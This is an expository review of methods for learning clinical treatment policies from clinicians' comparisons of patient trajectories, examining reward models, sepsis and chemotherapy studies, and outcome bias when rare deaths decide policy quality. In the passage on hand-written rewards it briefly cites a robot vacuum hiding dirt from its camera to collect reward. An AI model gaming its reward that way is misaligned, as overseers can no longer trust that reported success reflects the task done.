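# Learning clinical treatment policies from clinicians' preferences over patient trajectories when rare severe outcomes matter most

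## Treatment policies, patient trajectories and preference learning

A treatment policy, which statisticians call a dynamic treatment regime, is a set of rules for choosing a patient's treatment at each of several decision points, based on the patient's record so far. In anticoagulant dosing, for example, a doctor raises the dose when a blood test shows too little effect, lowers it when the test shows too much, and repeats the test at the next visit. Researchers in statistics and computer science have developed methods for learning such policies from data, hoping to find rules that serve patients better than current practice.

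Nearly all of these methods need a numerical score for how well each patient fared, because they search for the policy with the best average score. Sometimes a measure such as months of survival can serve as the score, but often somebody has to decide how many extra days in hospital are as bad as a stroke. In preference learning, clinicians instead judge which of two completed courses of care went better. An algorithm uses many such judgments to learn either a way of scoring outcomes or a policy directly.

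A trajectory is the full record of one course of care, including the patient's states, the treatments and the final outcome. A trajectory preference is a clinician's judgment of which of two trajectories is better. It is a kind of terminal feedback, because the clinician gives it once, after care has ended, and does not score the individual decisions. Such feedback is hardest to use when policies differ mainly in a tail outcome (a rare and severe result, such as a fatal bleed) that can determine which policy is better.

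### Histories, potential outcomes and the value of a policy

Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, set out the standard notation. Care has K decision points. Before decision k the clinic records measurements Lₖ, such as blood results or tumour size, and the patient then receives treatment Aₖ. After the last decision comes a final outcome Y, on a scale where larger is better. The history at decision k is everything recorded up to that point:

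Hₖ = (L₁, A₁, …, Lₖ₋₁, Aₖ₋₁, Lₖ)

A regime d is a list of K rules, where the rule dₖ uses only the history Hₖ to choose one treatment. In cancer immunotherapy, for instance, the choice may be whether to continue a drug, interrupt it or switch, and the review *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (2026) stresses that this choice cannot depend on future response, toxicity or survival.

Judging a regime means reasoning about treatments that patients did not receive. The potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have had under the treatment sequence a, possibly contrary to fact, and Y(d) is the outcome the patient would have had under the regime d. Each patient has many potential outcomes, of which the record can contain only one. The value of a regime is the average of its potential outcome over the population,

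V(d) = E[Y(d)],

and the optimal regime is the one with the highest value.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, uses different terms for the same objects. The patient's condition is a state, the treatment is an action, and each step yields a numerical reward. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these rewards. The statistical literature more often uses a single final outcome, which is the special case where every reward except the last is zero. For example, *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2013), which applies its method to anticoagulation, defines the optimal regime as the one that maximises an overall outcome measured after a series of visits.

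Q-learning, a method common to both fields, finds a regime by working backwards from the last decision. It first regresses the outcome on the history and the treatment at that decision, then selects the treatment with the highest predicted outcome. That highest predicted outcome becomes the response in a regression for the previous decision, and the process repeats until it reaches the first. Wang and Tom apply the method to 500 simulated individuals with two decisions and one measurement before each. The result is a simple regime that gives treatment at the first decision if the measurement is below 204 and at the second if it is below 312.

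### Randomised sequential trials and hospital records

How well data can support an estimate of a regime's value depends on how treatments were assigned. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial randomly assigns each patient to one of the treatment options at the first stage and again at every later stage. Tsiatis and Davidian (2024), in *A generalized logrank-type test for comparison of treatment regimes*, call this the ideal design for evaluating regimes with several stages. The investigators set the assignment probabilities, so they know them exactly. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* (2024) develops designs that change these probabilities during the trial, randomising each patient either to a whole regime at entry or separately at each decision.

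Clinicians chose the treatments in hospital records according to a behaviour policy that nobody wrote down. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so an effective drug can be associated with poor outcomes. The timing of visits has a similar effect. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* (2023) points out that most methods assume investigators fixed the visit times, whereas in health records the visits, treatments and outcome can all depend on the same patient characteristics, which produces spurious associations between treatment and outcome. Its example uses British primary care data to choose between two antidepressants, with a utility based on weight change. Estimating a treatment policy's value from such records requires causal assumptions about why each patient received each treatment.

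Records cover more patients than trials do, which matters a great deal for rare severe outcomes. If a regime kills one patient in a hundred, a trial with 300 patients on that regime will contain about three such deaths on average, and may by chance contain none.

### The cancer simulation and the reward of −60

A simulated chemotherapy trial drew attention to how hard it is to write down a reward. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, used it to illustrate their proposal that randomised trials could be used to discover regimens for life-threatening disease. Each of 1,000 virtual patients had a tumour size and a toxicity level, and received a random dose between 0 and 1 every month for six months, with a first dose of at least 0.5. Doses above 0.5 shrank the tumour and raised toxicity, while lower doses did the reverse. A large tumour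 also worsened toxicity, and toxicity increased tumour growth. The risk of death rose steeply with the sum of tumour size and toxicity. With both at 1 for a whole month, a patient had about a 13% chance of dying that month, and with both at 2, about 63%.

Q-learning needs numerical rewards, so the three statisticians chose 15 points for a cure, 5, 0 or −5 each for monthly changes in toxicity and tumour size, and −60 for death. They justified the large penalty for death by noting that overall survival is the primary endpoint of most late-stage cancer trials, but this doesn't explain why the penalty should be 60. They also wrote that it was unclear how changing the numbers would affect the regimens the method found.

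In a simulation that tested each regimen on 200 new patients, the learned regimen had a cumulative survival probability of about 44%, compared with 37.7% for the best constant dose and 0.3% for the maximum dose. More than half of the patients died even under the best policy, so any method had many deaths to learn from. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about rare severe outcomes.

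A finite penalty for death sets a rate of exchange between the risk of death and tumour control. If the penalty is 60 points and a month with a good tumour result adds 5, a policy that secures that month scores higher as long as it adds less than about a one-in-twelve risk of death (ignoring the rewards a dead patient can no longer earn). With a penalty of 600, the limit would be one in 120, and neither figure is based on anything in oncology.

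An infinite penalty does not help either. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) use death in the cancer simulation as their example of an event to avoid at any cost, and note that an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms. Every policy with any risk of death would have a value of minus infinity, so a policy that kills one patient in a thousand would tie with one that kills half. The survey lists three other problems with hand-written rewards. First, the right trade-off between several goals may be unknown. Second, a reward often has to guide the learning process as well as define the goal, and these two purposes can conflict. Third, a system may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may cover up dirt so that its camera does not detect it.

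### Comparisons in place of rewards

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) called the reward of −60 "a rather arbitrary number". They kept the tumour model but replaced the rewards with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. The rule prefers a course in which the patient survives to one in which the patient dies. If both patients die, the courses are incomparable. If both survive, one course is at least as good as the other when its highest toxicity over the six months and its final tumour size are both no greater. If one survivor had less toxicity and the other a smaller tumour, the courses are also incomparable. The rule therefore gives only a partial order, and it needs no numerical trade-off between toxicity, tumour size and death.

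For training they simulated 1,000 patients over six months, with four possible monthly doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. From a given state, the algorithm simulated what followed each dose if the current policy chose all the later ones. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), the longer journal version of the same work, gives the details. For each pair of doses, the algorithm compared ten pairs of trajectories and recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. A logistic regression for each pair of doses then learned to predict the winner from tumour size and toxicity. For a new patient, each regression votes for a dose, and the policy chooses the dose with the most votes. This policy replaced the old one, and the process repeated for at most ten rounds.

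On 200 new virtual patients, the four constant doses performed as expected, with higher doses giving smaller tumours but more toxicity. The learned policy's average toxicity lay between those of the constant 0.4 and 0.7 doses. Its averages fell outside the convex hull of the constant policies, which means that randomly assigning patients to constant doses could not beat it on both toxicity and tumour size. A policy that picked a random dose each month fell inside the hull. The 2011 paper did not compare death rates, but in the 2012 version the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than the constant and random policies.

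This was a reasonable start at showing that comparisons can replace rewards, but a computer, not clinicians, made the comparisons, using a rule the researchers wrote. The algorithm could also simulate two different paths for the same patient from the same month, which is possible only in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues call the availability of such a simulator a strong assumption.

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, returned to the simulation to compare several methods, testing each learned policy on 300 virtual patients and repeating the training 100 times. The 2011 method earned less total reward, with the −60 included, than the other learning methods. But with fewer than 4,000 training episodes, the preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the reward-based ones. The group also noted that the comparison rule loses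 a lot of information when death is common. If a fraction p of patients die, at least p² of all pairs consist of two deaths and provide no information. At the death rate of Zhao and colleagues' best regimen, that is nearly a third of the pairs. They therefore altered the model so that more patients survived, though still fewer than half. The preference-based methods then earned no more reward than constant or random dosing, yet had the best survival of all. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspected that the reward did not express the real objective in this scenario. That seems right, because if survival matters most, a policy that saves more patients but earns less reward is evidence that the reward is poorly chosen.

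### From comparisons to a reward model, and from there to a policy

The 2011 method ranks doses and never gives a trajectory a number. The more common route today goes back to numbers, but takes them from the comparisons. It begins by fitting a reward model, a function that assigns a reward r(s, a) to taking action a in state s. The score of a trajectory τ is the sum over its steps:

R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

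The Bradley–Terry model links scores to judgments. It makes the probability that a clinician prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]))

If two trajectories have equal scores, the clinician is equally likely to choose either. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring trajectory about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Under this model, a clinician sometimes picks the worse trajectory, but does so less often as the difference grows. Some versions multiply the difference by a constant that represents how consistent the clinician is.

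Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters of r that make the clinicians' judgments most probable, by maximising the sum of log P(preferred ≻ rejected) over all judged pairs. If 100 clinicians compare the same two trajectories and 73 choose the first, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

Once the reward model is fitted, its rewards replace the hand-written ones, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method, such as Q-learning, searches for the policy with the highest expected score. Learning the reward separately from the policy is convenient because the reward model can score new trajectories without anyone asking clinicians again. However, Wirth and colleagues warn that this separation also means errors in the fitted function can carry over into the policy.

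They also point out that when two trajectories start from different states, a preference between them may reflect the starting states rather than the treatments. In 2017 they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs in practice. The problem seems minor in robotics, where a robot can start twice from the same position, but it is serious in a hospital, where two patients hardly ever arrive in the same condition.

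Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues (2024), in *Construction de récompenses par apprentissage par préférences*, applied this two-stage approach to dynamic treatment regimes. A physician compares patient trajectories, a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into rewards, and standard reinforcement learning uses those rewards to learn a treatment policy. The paper's printed formula has the sign of the difference reversed. Michael Kosorok, a co-author, also helped write the 2009 simulation, and the new paper describes that simulation's −60 as arbitrary. The planned test uses the same chemotherapy model but replaces the physician with a comparison rule adapted from Fürnkranz and colleagues. The paper reports no results.

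The comparison rule leaves some pairs without a winner, such as two patients who die at the same time, or two survivors of whom one has less toxicity and the other a smaller tumour. A reward model gives every trajectory a number, so it ranks those pairs too, or calls them exactly equal, whether or not any physician would. Fitting the model therefore reintroduces rates of exchange between toxicity, tumour size and death.

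### Regimes A and B

Suppose a hospital can treat the same group of patients under either of two regimes. Under regime A, 99% of patients go home on day 5 and 1% die of a bleed. Under regime B, everyone goes home on day 7. Going home on day 5 is worth 1, going home on day 7 is worth 0.95, and death has an unknown value u. Which regime is better depends on u, but clinicians can supply only comparisons between trajectories, and those may not determine u.

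## How clinicians' judgments of whole courses of care are collected

To choose between regimes A and B, the hospital needs evidence of how its clinicians weigh a fatal bleed against two extra days in bed. It can ask them to compare finished courses of care. It can also look for their opinions in their notes, the computer advice they overrode and the treatments they chose. These sources differ in what researchers observe and what they must assume to interpret it as a preference.

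| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Which of two completed courses a clinician thinks went better | The description includes everything that matters to the judgment |
| Score from clinical notes | A discharge summary, which a person or program later grades | The grade matches how clinicians would judge the course |
| Override | A clinician rejecting or changing a system's advice | The clinician thought the alternative was better for the patient, and didn't simply lack time or skill |
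| Treatment decision | The treatment each patient received and what followed | Clinicians were trying to serve the patient's interests and roughly knew what each treatment would do |

Overrides and treatment decisions come before the outcome, so they reflect what a clinician expects to happen. Only comparisons and notes can record a clinician's judgment of a course that has ended.

### Direct comparisons and rankings

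The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than scores. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) builds a sepsis severity score on this idea. Experts struggle to score how ill a patient is, but they can often tell which of two times the patient was more ill, and they may skip a pair if the order is unclear. Published guidelines can supply further comparisons automatically. Dyagilev and Saria also wanted to avoid training the score on later events such as septic shock. If doctors always treat a group of high-risk patients in time, those patients never have the event, and an algorithm trained on events will rate their early symptoms as harmless.

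*DOSE* (2026), which presents a method for grading disease severity, cites a study in which experts judged images of an eye disease in premature babies. The experts agreed poorly when they assigned the images to severity categories, and considerably better when they compared them with each other. But an image or an hour in intensive care is much simpler than a whole hospital stay, so neither paper shows that whole courses of care are easy to compare.

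Infectious-disease researchers have come closer to collecting judgments of whole courses of care with the desirability of outcome ranking, a way of analysing trials by how each patient fared overall. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* describes the first step as defining ordered categories that sum up the benefits and harms to a patient. *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia* (Finer, Pulia and colleagues, 2025) built such categories from nine short cases describing how a patient might be doing two weeks after arriving at the emergency department. The cases covered lingering symptoms, side effects of antibiotics, readmission and death. Twenty-five physicians and 20 patients ranked them from most to least desirable. Each ranking of nine cases contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is a way to collect many comparisons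 with little effort.

Physicians and patients differed significantly on seven of the nine cases. Patients ranked nausea and *Clostridioides difficile* infection (a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on) as worse than physicians did, while physicians ranked readmission and death as worse than patients did. Both groups put death last overall, though three patients ranked it as better than some other outcomes. *Development of a Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)* also collected rankings for skin infections, using focus groups in which 24 providers, 30 patients and 8 parents ranked ten outcomes.

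The pneumonia cases describe how patients ended up but not the sequence of treatment decisions, so ranking them means judging outcomes more than trajectories. Finer and colleagues also acknowledge that their ranking does not measure how far apart neighbouring outcomes are. A clinician who ranked the three outcomes in regimes A and B would put day 5 first, day 7 second and death last, whether u was 0 or −1,000.

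### Preferences generated from a treatment goal

In *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kamra and Liu replace the clinician with a written rule, as Cheng and colleagues did, and call it a treatment goal. Under their simplest goal, a course in which the simulated patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies, and two courses with the same ending are tied. Other goals also favour a smaller tumour and less toxicity or, in a sepsis simulation, fewer two-hour sessions of blood purification. Two policies treat the same simulated patient from the same starting state, and the resulting courses are compared using the rule. The researchers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on these comparisons and use it to train both policies.

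In the chemotherapy simulation of Zhao and colleagues, policies trained with the survival-only goal kept 31.5% of patients alive, compared with 27.0% for a policy trained on a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 19.9% for the best constant dose. Ranking survival above death gives the same information about outcomes as the +1 and −1, so the improvement can't come from knowing more about what clinicians want. It probably comes from the learning process, since the reward model gives a signal every month and the hand-written reward gives one only at the end.

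Most patients died, so most pairs were ties, and only about 2,000 of 10,000 had a winner. When Xu and colleagues trained on only the pairs with a winner, survival was poor, and the reward model predicted preferences of 75% to 25% between courses that the rule had left tied. They then counted each tie as half a win for each side, and survival rose above 30%. This treats incomparable courses as equally good, so under the survival-only goal, a death in the first month counts the same as a death in the sixth.

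No human rates the trajectories, so these data contain no mistakes, no disagreement between doctors and no cases where a doctor would hesitate. The experiments show that an algorithm can recover a stated goal from comparisons, but not what clinicians value, because the researchers decided beforehand that survival comes first.

### Scores drawn from discharge summaries

A discharge summary is a clinician's account of a whole hospital stay, and hospitals already have many of them. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), a method that turns these summaries into a reward function for sepsis treatment.

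The data cover 25,370 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and the patient died in 3,877 of them. Each trajectory covers the period from 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after it, in at most 18 four-hour steps. The state consists of 48 clinical variables. The action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

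A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then grades each stay from its discharge summary:

- 1: abrupt or early death, possibly avoidable
- 2: death after a prolonged or expected decline
- 3: survival with a poor outcome, such as new dependence on dialysis
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

The prompt is to rate the absolute quality of a single case, without comparing it with other patients. The model also gives each summary a relevance score η between 0 and 1, which is higher when the text clearly describes how doctors managed the sepsis. In the paper's sample case, a man with low blood pressure came off vasopressors quickly, received two coronary stents and went home. The model scored his case 4 for quality and the summary 0.82 for relevance.

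This design derives pairs from the grades, so nobody compares two courses directly. Stay i is preferred to stay j if its grade yᵢ is higher than yⱼ, and stays with equal grades never form a pair. This saves a lot of work, because 25,370 stays make about 322 million possible pairs, and one grade per stay orders all of them except the ties. Tan and colleagues sample from these pairs, requiring a minimum difference in grade.

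The next step fits a reward model, here a neural network, to the pairs. With R(τ) again the sum of a trajectory's step rewards, the loss for a pair in which i beats j is

w · log(1 + exp(m − [R(τᵢ) − R(τⱼ)])),

where w = (yᵢ − yⱼ) · ηᵢ · ηⱼ and m = m₀ + α(yᵢ − yⱼ).

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. When a pair's grades are further apart, the margin m raises the required difference in score and the weight w makes the pair count for more. At equal relevance, a pair graded 5 and 1 has four times the weight of a pair graded 5 and 4. Another term penalises large step rewards.

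The grade covers the whole hospital stay, but the trajectory stops 48 hours after diagnosis. If a patient dies a week later, the low grade is assigned to a trajectory that ends days before the death. The network therefore learns which early states and treatments tend to precede a bad outcome, but those treatments may not have caused it.

### How well the sepsis grades and rewards hold up

Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries on the same five-point scale. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa was 0.910 between the language model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians themselves. The grades matched exactly in 72% and 74% of cases, respectively. The kappas for the relevance scores were lower, at 0.661 and 0.684.

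On this evidence, the language model applies the scale about as consistently as a clinician does. But the clinicians were given the scale and weren't asked to compare patients directly. If the 150 summaries had the same mix of outcomes as the whole cohort, about 23 described deaths, and a complication that affects one patient in a hundred would have appeared once or twice.

The learned reward also correlates with recorded outcomes. Its rank correlation was −0.57 with death in hospital and 0.48 with organ-support-free days, the days in the first week that a patient spent alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. A reward based only on survival had correlations of −0.64 and 0.38. When the researchers shuffled the grades among patients and refitted the reward, no correlation exceeded 0.12 in absolute value.

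The correlation with death is stronger than it looks. When 15% of patients die, a finely graded reward can't have a correlation much stronger than −0.62, even if it ranks every death below every survivor. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be the same whether the reward placed deaths just below survivors or a thousand points below them. It therefore doesn't show how heavily the reward penalizes death.

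For an external test, Tan and colleagues trained a second reward on the Boston data, using only variables that a Dutch database also contained, and applied it unchanged to 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. This reward had a correlation of −0.69 with death and 0.74 with organ-support-free days. The ordering of patients thus seems to hold at another hospital, although this test again compared the reward with recorded outcomes, not with clinicians' judgments of these patients.

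The researchers trained the treatment policy with a conservative form of Q-learning, which assigns lower values to treatments that the data don't support well. They evaluated it by relating each patient's outcome to the distance between the doses the patient received and the doses the policy recommended, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of baseline severity. An increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with 62% higher odds of death, similar to the result for a policy trained on survival alone. It was also associated with 0.84 fewer organ-support-free days, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-trained policy.

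These are associations, as Tan and colleagues state, and they don't show what would happen if doctors followed the policy. The policy recommends minimal treatment for less ill patients and moderate treatment for sicker ones. Patients who received far more than that were often deteriorating, and adjusting for their condition at baseline doesn't remove later differences. Treatment that differed greatly from the policy also involved much heavier use of fluids and vasopressors. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment, but the same pattern would be expected if doctors gave more treatment to patients who were getting worse.

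The group chose this method because each policy had been trained on a different reward, so the policies' estimated values were hard to compare. Estimating every policy's effect on one shared outcome, such as survival, would have avoided that problem but still required causal assumptions.

### Where the sepsis design fixes the severity of death

The five grades rank outcomes, but the loss function also uses the distances between them. Death after a decline (2) and survival with a poor outcome (3) are one point apart, as are partial recovery (4) and good recovery (5), so at equal relevance the two pairs get the same weight and margin.

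Suppose the grades are treated as values. Policy P gives everyone a good recovery except for a fraction p of patients, who die abruptly, so its average grade is 5 − 4p. Policy Q gives everyone a partial recovery, for an average of 4. Policy P would then be better as long as fewer than 25% of patients died. Few clinicians would accept that trade, and the ones who checked the grades never had to consider it. The fitted reward isn't identical to the grades, and the network could place deaths further below the other outcomes, but the grades contain no information that would justify a particular larger gap.

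The line between death and survival is also drawn partly by convention. The prompt strongly favours a score of 3 for a patient who goes to a hospice, a point or two above a death in hospital. The same paper evaluates policies with a separate discharge score, which gives both outcomes a 0.

Tan and colleagues compress severity further when they process the step rewards. They clip the rewards at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which gives the worst 1% of steps the same value. They then apply tanh(r/c), which squashes each reward into the range from −1 to 1. They describe this as preserving relative ordering. It does preserve the order of single steps, apart from the ties that clipping creates, but it can change the order of whole trajectories.

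With c = 1, suppose one short course has step rewards of 1 and −3, and another has −0.75 twice. Their raw totals are −2 and −1.5, so the first course is worse. After squashing, the totals are about −0.23 and −1.27, so the first course looks much better. An otherwise smooth recovery with a fatal bleed, as under regime A, has this pattern of good steps and one disastrous one. A trajectory has at most 18 steps, so its squashed total cannot fall below −18.

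The researchers use bounded rewards to make the learning algorithm more stable. The distortion may matter little for common outcomes. But when a rare death decides which policy is better, the comparison depends on the spacing of the grades and the choice of c, neither of which came from clinicians' preferences.

### Overrides of a system's advice

Clinicians also express opinions when they override a computer's recommendation. A review of medication alerts found override rates between 46% and 96%. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating each override as a preference for what the clinician did over what the system advised. In their running example, the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions, for a patient with heart failure, but the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead.

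A clinician may override advice because they know something that isn't in the record, disagree on medical grounds, have no time during the visit, must follow a clinic rule that requires a specialist's approval, or have never started a patient on the drug and don't feel able to. Only medical disagreement is direct evidence about which action is better. Clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer the reason from patterns such as whether experienced colleagues accept the same advice.

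To separate competence from preference, Singh and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

P(a′ ≻ r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(κ) · [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

Here, s is the patient's state, c is the payment contract the clinic works under, and κ is the clinician's competence in that area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher κ makes β larger, so the choices of more competent clinicians follow the reward more closely and get more weight when the reward is fitted. Because R depends on c, the same treatment for the same patient can have a different value under a different contract, so R does not measure only how well the patient fares.

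The paper is mainly concerned with what it calls suppression bias, in which a system stops giving advice that is correct but hard to follow. If 70% of clinicians have a competence of about 0.2 and override a good recommendation, while the other 30% are skilled and accept it, weighting their choices equally would teach the system that the recommendation was bad. If choices are instead weighted in proportion to β, the system learns the recommendation was good only if each skilled clinician's β is more than about 2.3 times each unskilled clinician's. The proposal requires only that β₀ and β₁ be positive, which doesn't guarantee such a ratio.

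The formula also fits poorly with the behaviour it is meant to explain. Since β is always positive, even the least competent clinician should choose the better action at least half the time, but in one of the paper's own illustrations, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override the correct advice. Low confidence pushes people towards referral, whereas under the formula their choices can only become more random. The method therefore relies heavily on recognising such overrides and giving them less weight.

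Competence and reward have to be estimated together. The procedure rates clinicians by how well the current reward predicts their choices, refits the reward using those ratings, and repeats. This works only if clinicians differ in competence. It is also circular, because clinicians who agree with the current reward are rated as competent and so shape the next one, which would strengthen any bias that skilled clinicians share.

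As a safeguard, Singh and colleagues would test the final reward on separate data and discard it if the actions it favours are associated with worse patient outcomes. They stress that this test needs proper causal analysis. Like a small trial, it is also poor at detecting rare harms. If the system wrongly stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the mistake may never come to light. The proposal grew out of a company's work with clinics, and the paper contains no results that test it.

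### Treatment decisions as signs of a utility

Ordinary prescribing contains information about what doctors are trying to achieve, even when no computer is advising them. Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, use it to work out how doctors balance two outcomes. Inferring a goal from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Its classical versions assume the observed decisions are close to optimal, whereas Luckett and colleagues assume only that doctors aim for the best treatment and sometimes succeed.

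Their method handles one decision between two treatments. If Y and Z are the two outcomes, both scored so that higher is better, the utility is

u = ωY + (1 − ω)Z,

where the unknown weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Two regressions first predict Y and Z for each patient under each treatment. Any value of ω then implies a best treatment for every patient. The model says that the doctor chooses that treatment with some probability, which may depend on the patient's characteristics. The algorithm tries a grid of values for ω, fits the probability by logistic regression at each one, and keeps the ω that makes the recorded decisions most likely. A more flexible version lets ω vary between patients.

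In simulations, this worked well when doctors were usually right. With 500 patients, a true ω of 0.25 and doctors who chose correctly 80% of the time, the estimates averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 100 patients and doctors who chose correctly 60% of the time, the average was 0.29 but the standard deviation was 0.22, so the estimate from a single study could have been almost anywhere in the lower half of the scale.

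Luckett and colleagues then applied the method to an observational study of bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants may relieve depression but can trigger mania. Using the simplest version of the method, they estimated weights of 0.115 for depression and 0.885 for mania. They also estimated that patients had received the optimal treatment only about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

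That number casts doubt on the estimated weight. If doctors' accuracy is assumed to be the same for all patients, the likelihood depends only on the share of decisions that match the supposedly best treatment. It is highest when this share is furthest from one half, in either direction. The method can therefore select a utility that doctors mostly acted against, as it did in the bipolar data. A second analysis balanced depression against side effects. Using the same patients and prescriptions, it estimated the weight on depression as 0.798 when doctors' accuracy was assumed constant and 0.034 when it could vary between patients, which almost reversed the conclusion about what doctors valued.

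The approach also requires more causal knowledge than asking clinicians does. The two regressions have to capture the effects of each treatment, so the records must contain every patient characteristic that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Doctors also act on the risks they perceive. If a doctor chooses regime B over regime A, we can't tell from the choice alone whether the doctor considers a fatal bleed extremely bad or believes that it happens to far more than one patient in a hundred.

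## Hindsight and disagreement in clinicians' judgments

A good decision can have a bad outcome. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients with an irregular heartbeat, five will die of a stroke if nobody takes an anticoagulant. If all 100 take the drug, one will die of a stroke and another of a bleed. Three fewer patients die with the drug, so a doctor who can't tell in advance who will bleed is right to prescribe it to everyone, including the patient who dies of a bleed.

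A clinician who reviews that patient's record already knows about the bleed and may conclude that the prescription was a mistake. Outcome bias is the effect of knowing the result on how good a decision seems. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think the result was more predictable than it was. Raters should consider the outcome, such as a death, when asked which of two courses went better, but not when asked which patient received better care, provided the record contains everything the doctor knew.

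### Identical care with different endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose bypass surgery for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The students already knew the risk, so they learned nothing new about it from his death. The researchers later questioned eight of the students. Seven said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but those seven also showed the bias.

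Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64, with a wide confidence interval (0.21 to 1.08).

Physicians judge colleagues' care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient came to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.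 The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave 62 supervisors of Dutch trainee doctors six cases in which the trainee failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered, above the Dutch pass mark of 6, and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the outcome, so asking raters for their reasons is unlikely to reveal that the outcome affected their scores.

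*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative experiment for preference learning. It randomly varied the endings of four cases shown to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, and included a group that was not told the ending. The table shows how many rated the care as adequate in three of the cases.

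| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Bad ending | Ending hidden | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Physicians' judgments of good care changed mainly when the outcome was bad, which made them harsher. For poor care, a good outcome had the larger effect and made their judgments more lenient, although the confidence intervals for 8% and 24% overlap slightly. Knowing the outcome also changed their estimates of the risk. In the abdominal pain case, they put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% when the outcome was hidden and 32% when they were told it was bad.

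Physicians showed no bias in the fourth case, a headache with excellent care. They estimated the risk at 7 to 8% whichever ending they read, and Plaum and colleagues suggest that everyone recognised the bad outcome as rare. This is the closest of the four cases to a correct prescription followed by a fatal bleed, so it offers some hope that physicians can forgive a rare disaster. But it is only one case, it combined a rare outcome with excellent care, and the bypass ratings show that stating the risk isn't enough to prevent the bias.

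### The effect on a reward model

Suppose clinicians compare decisions made under regimes A and B without seeing the patients' outcomes, and favour A in 73% of pairs. A Bradley–Terry model would then score A one point higher than B. Suppose that when they can see the outcomes, they favour A in only 20% of pairs where A's patient bled to death, and still in 73% of the rest. If the hospital samples pairs at random and only 1% include such a death, A's overall share drops to 72.5% and its lead to 0.97.

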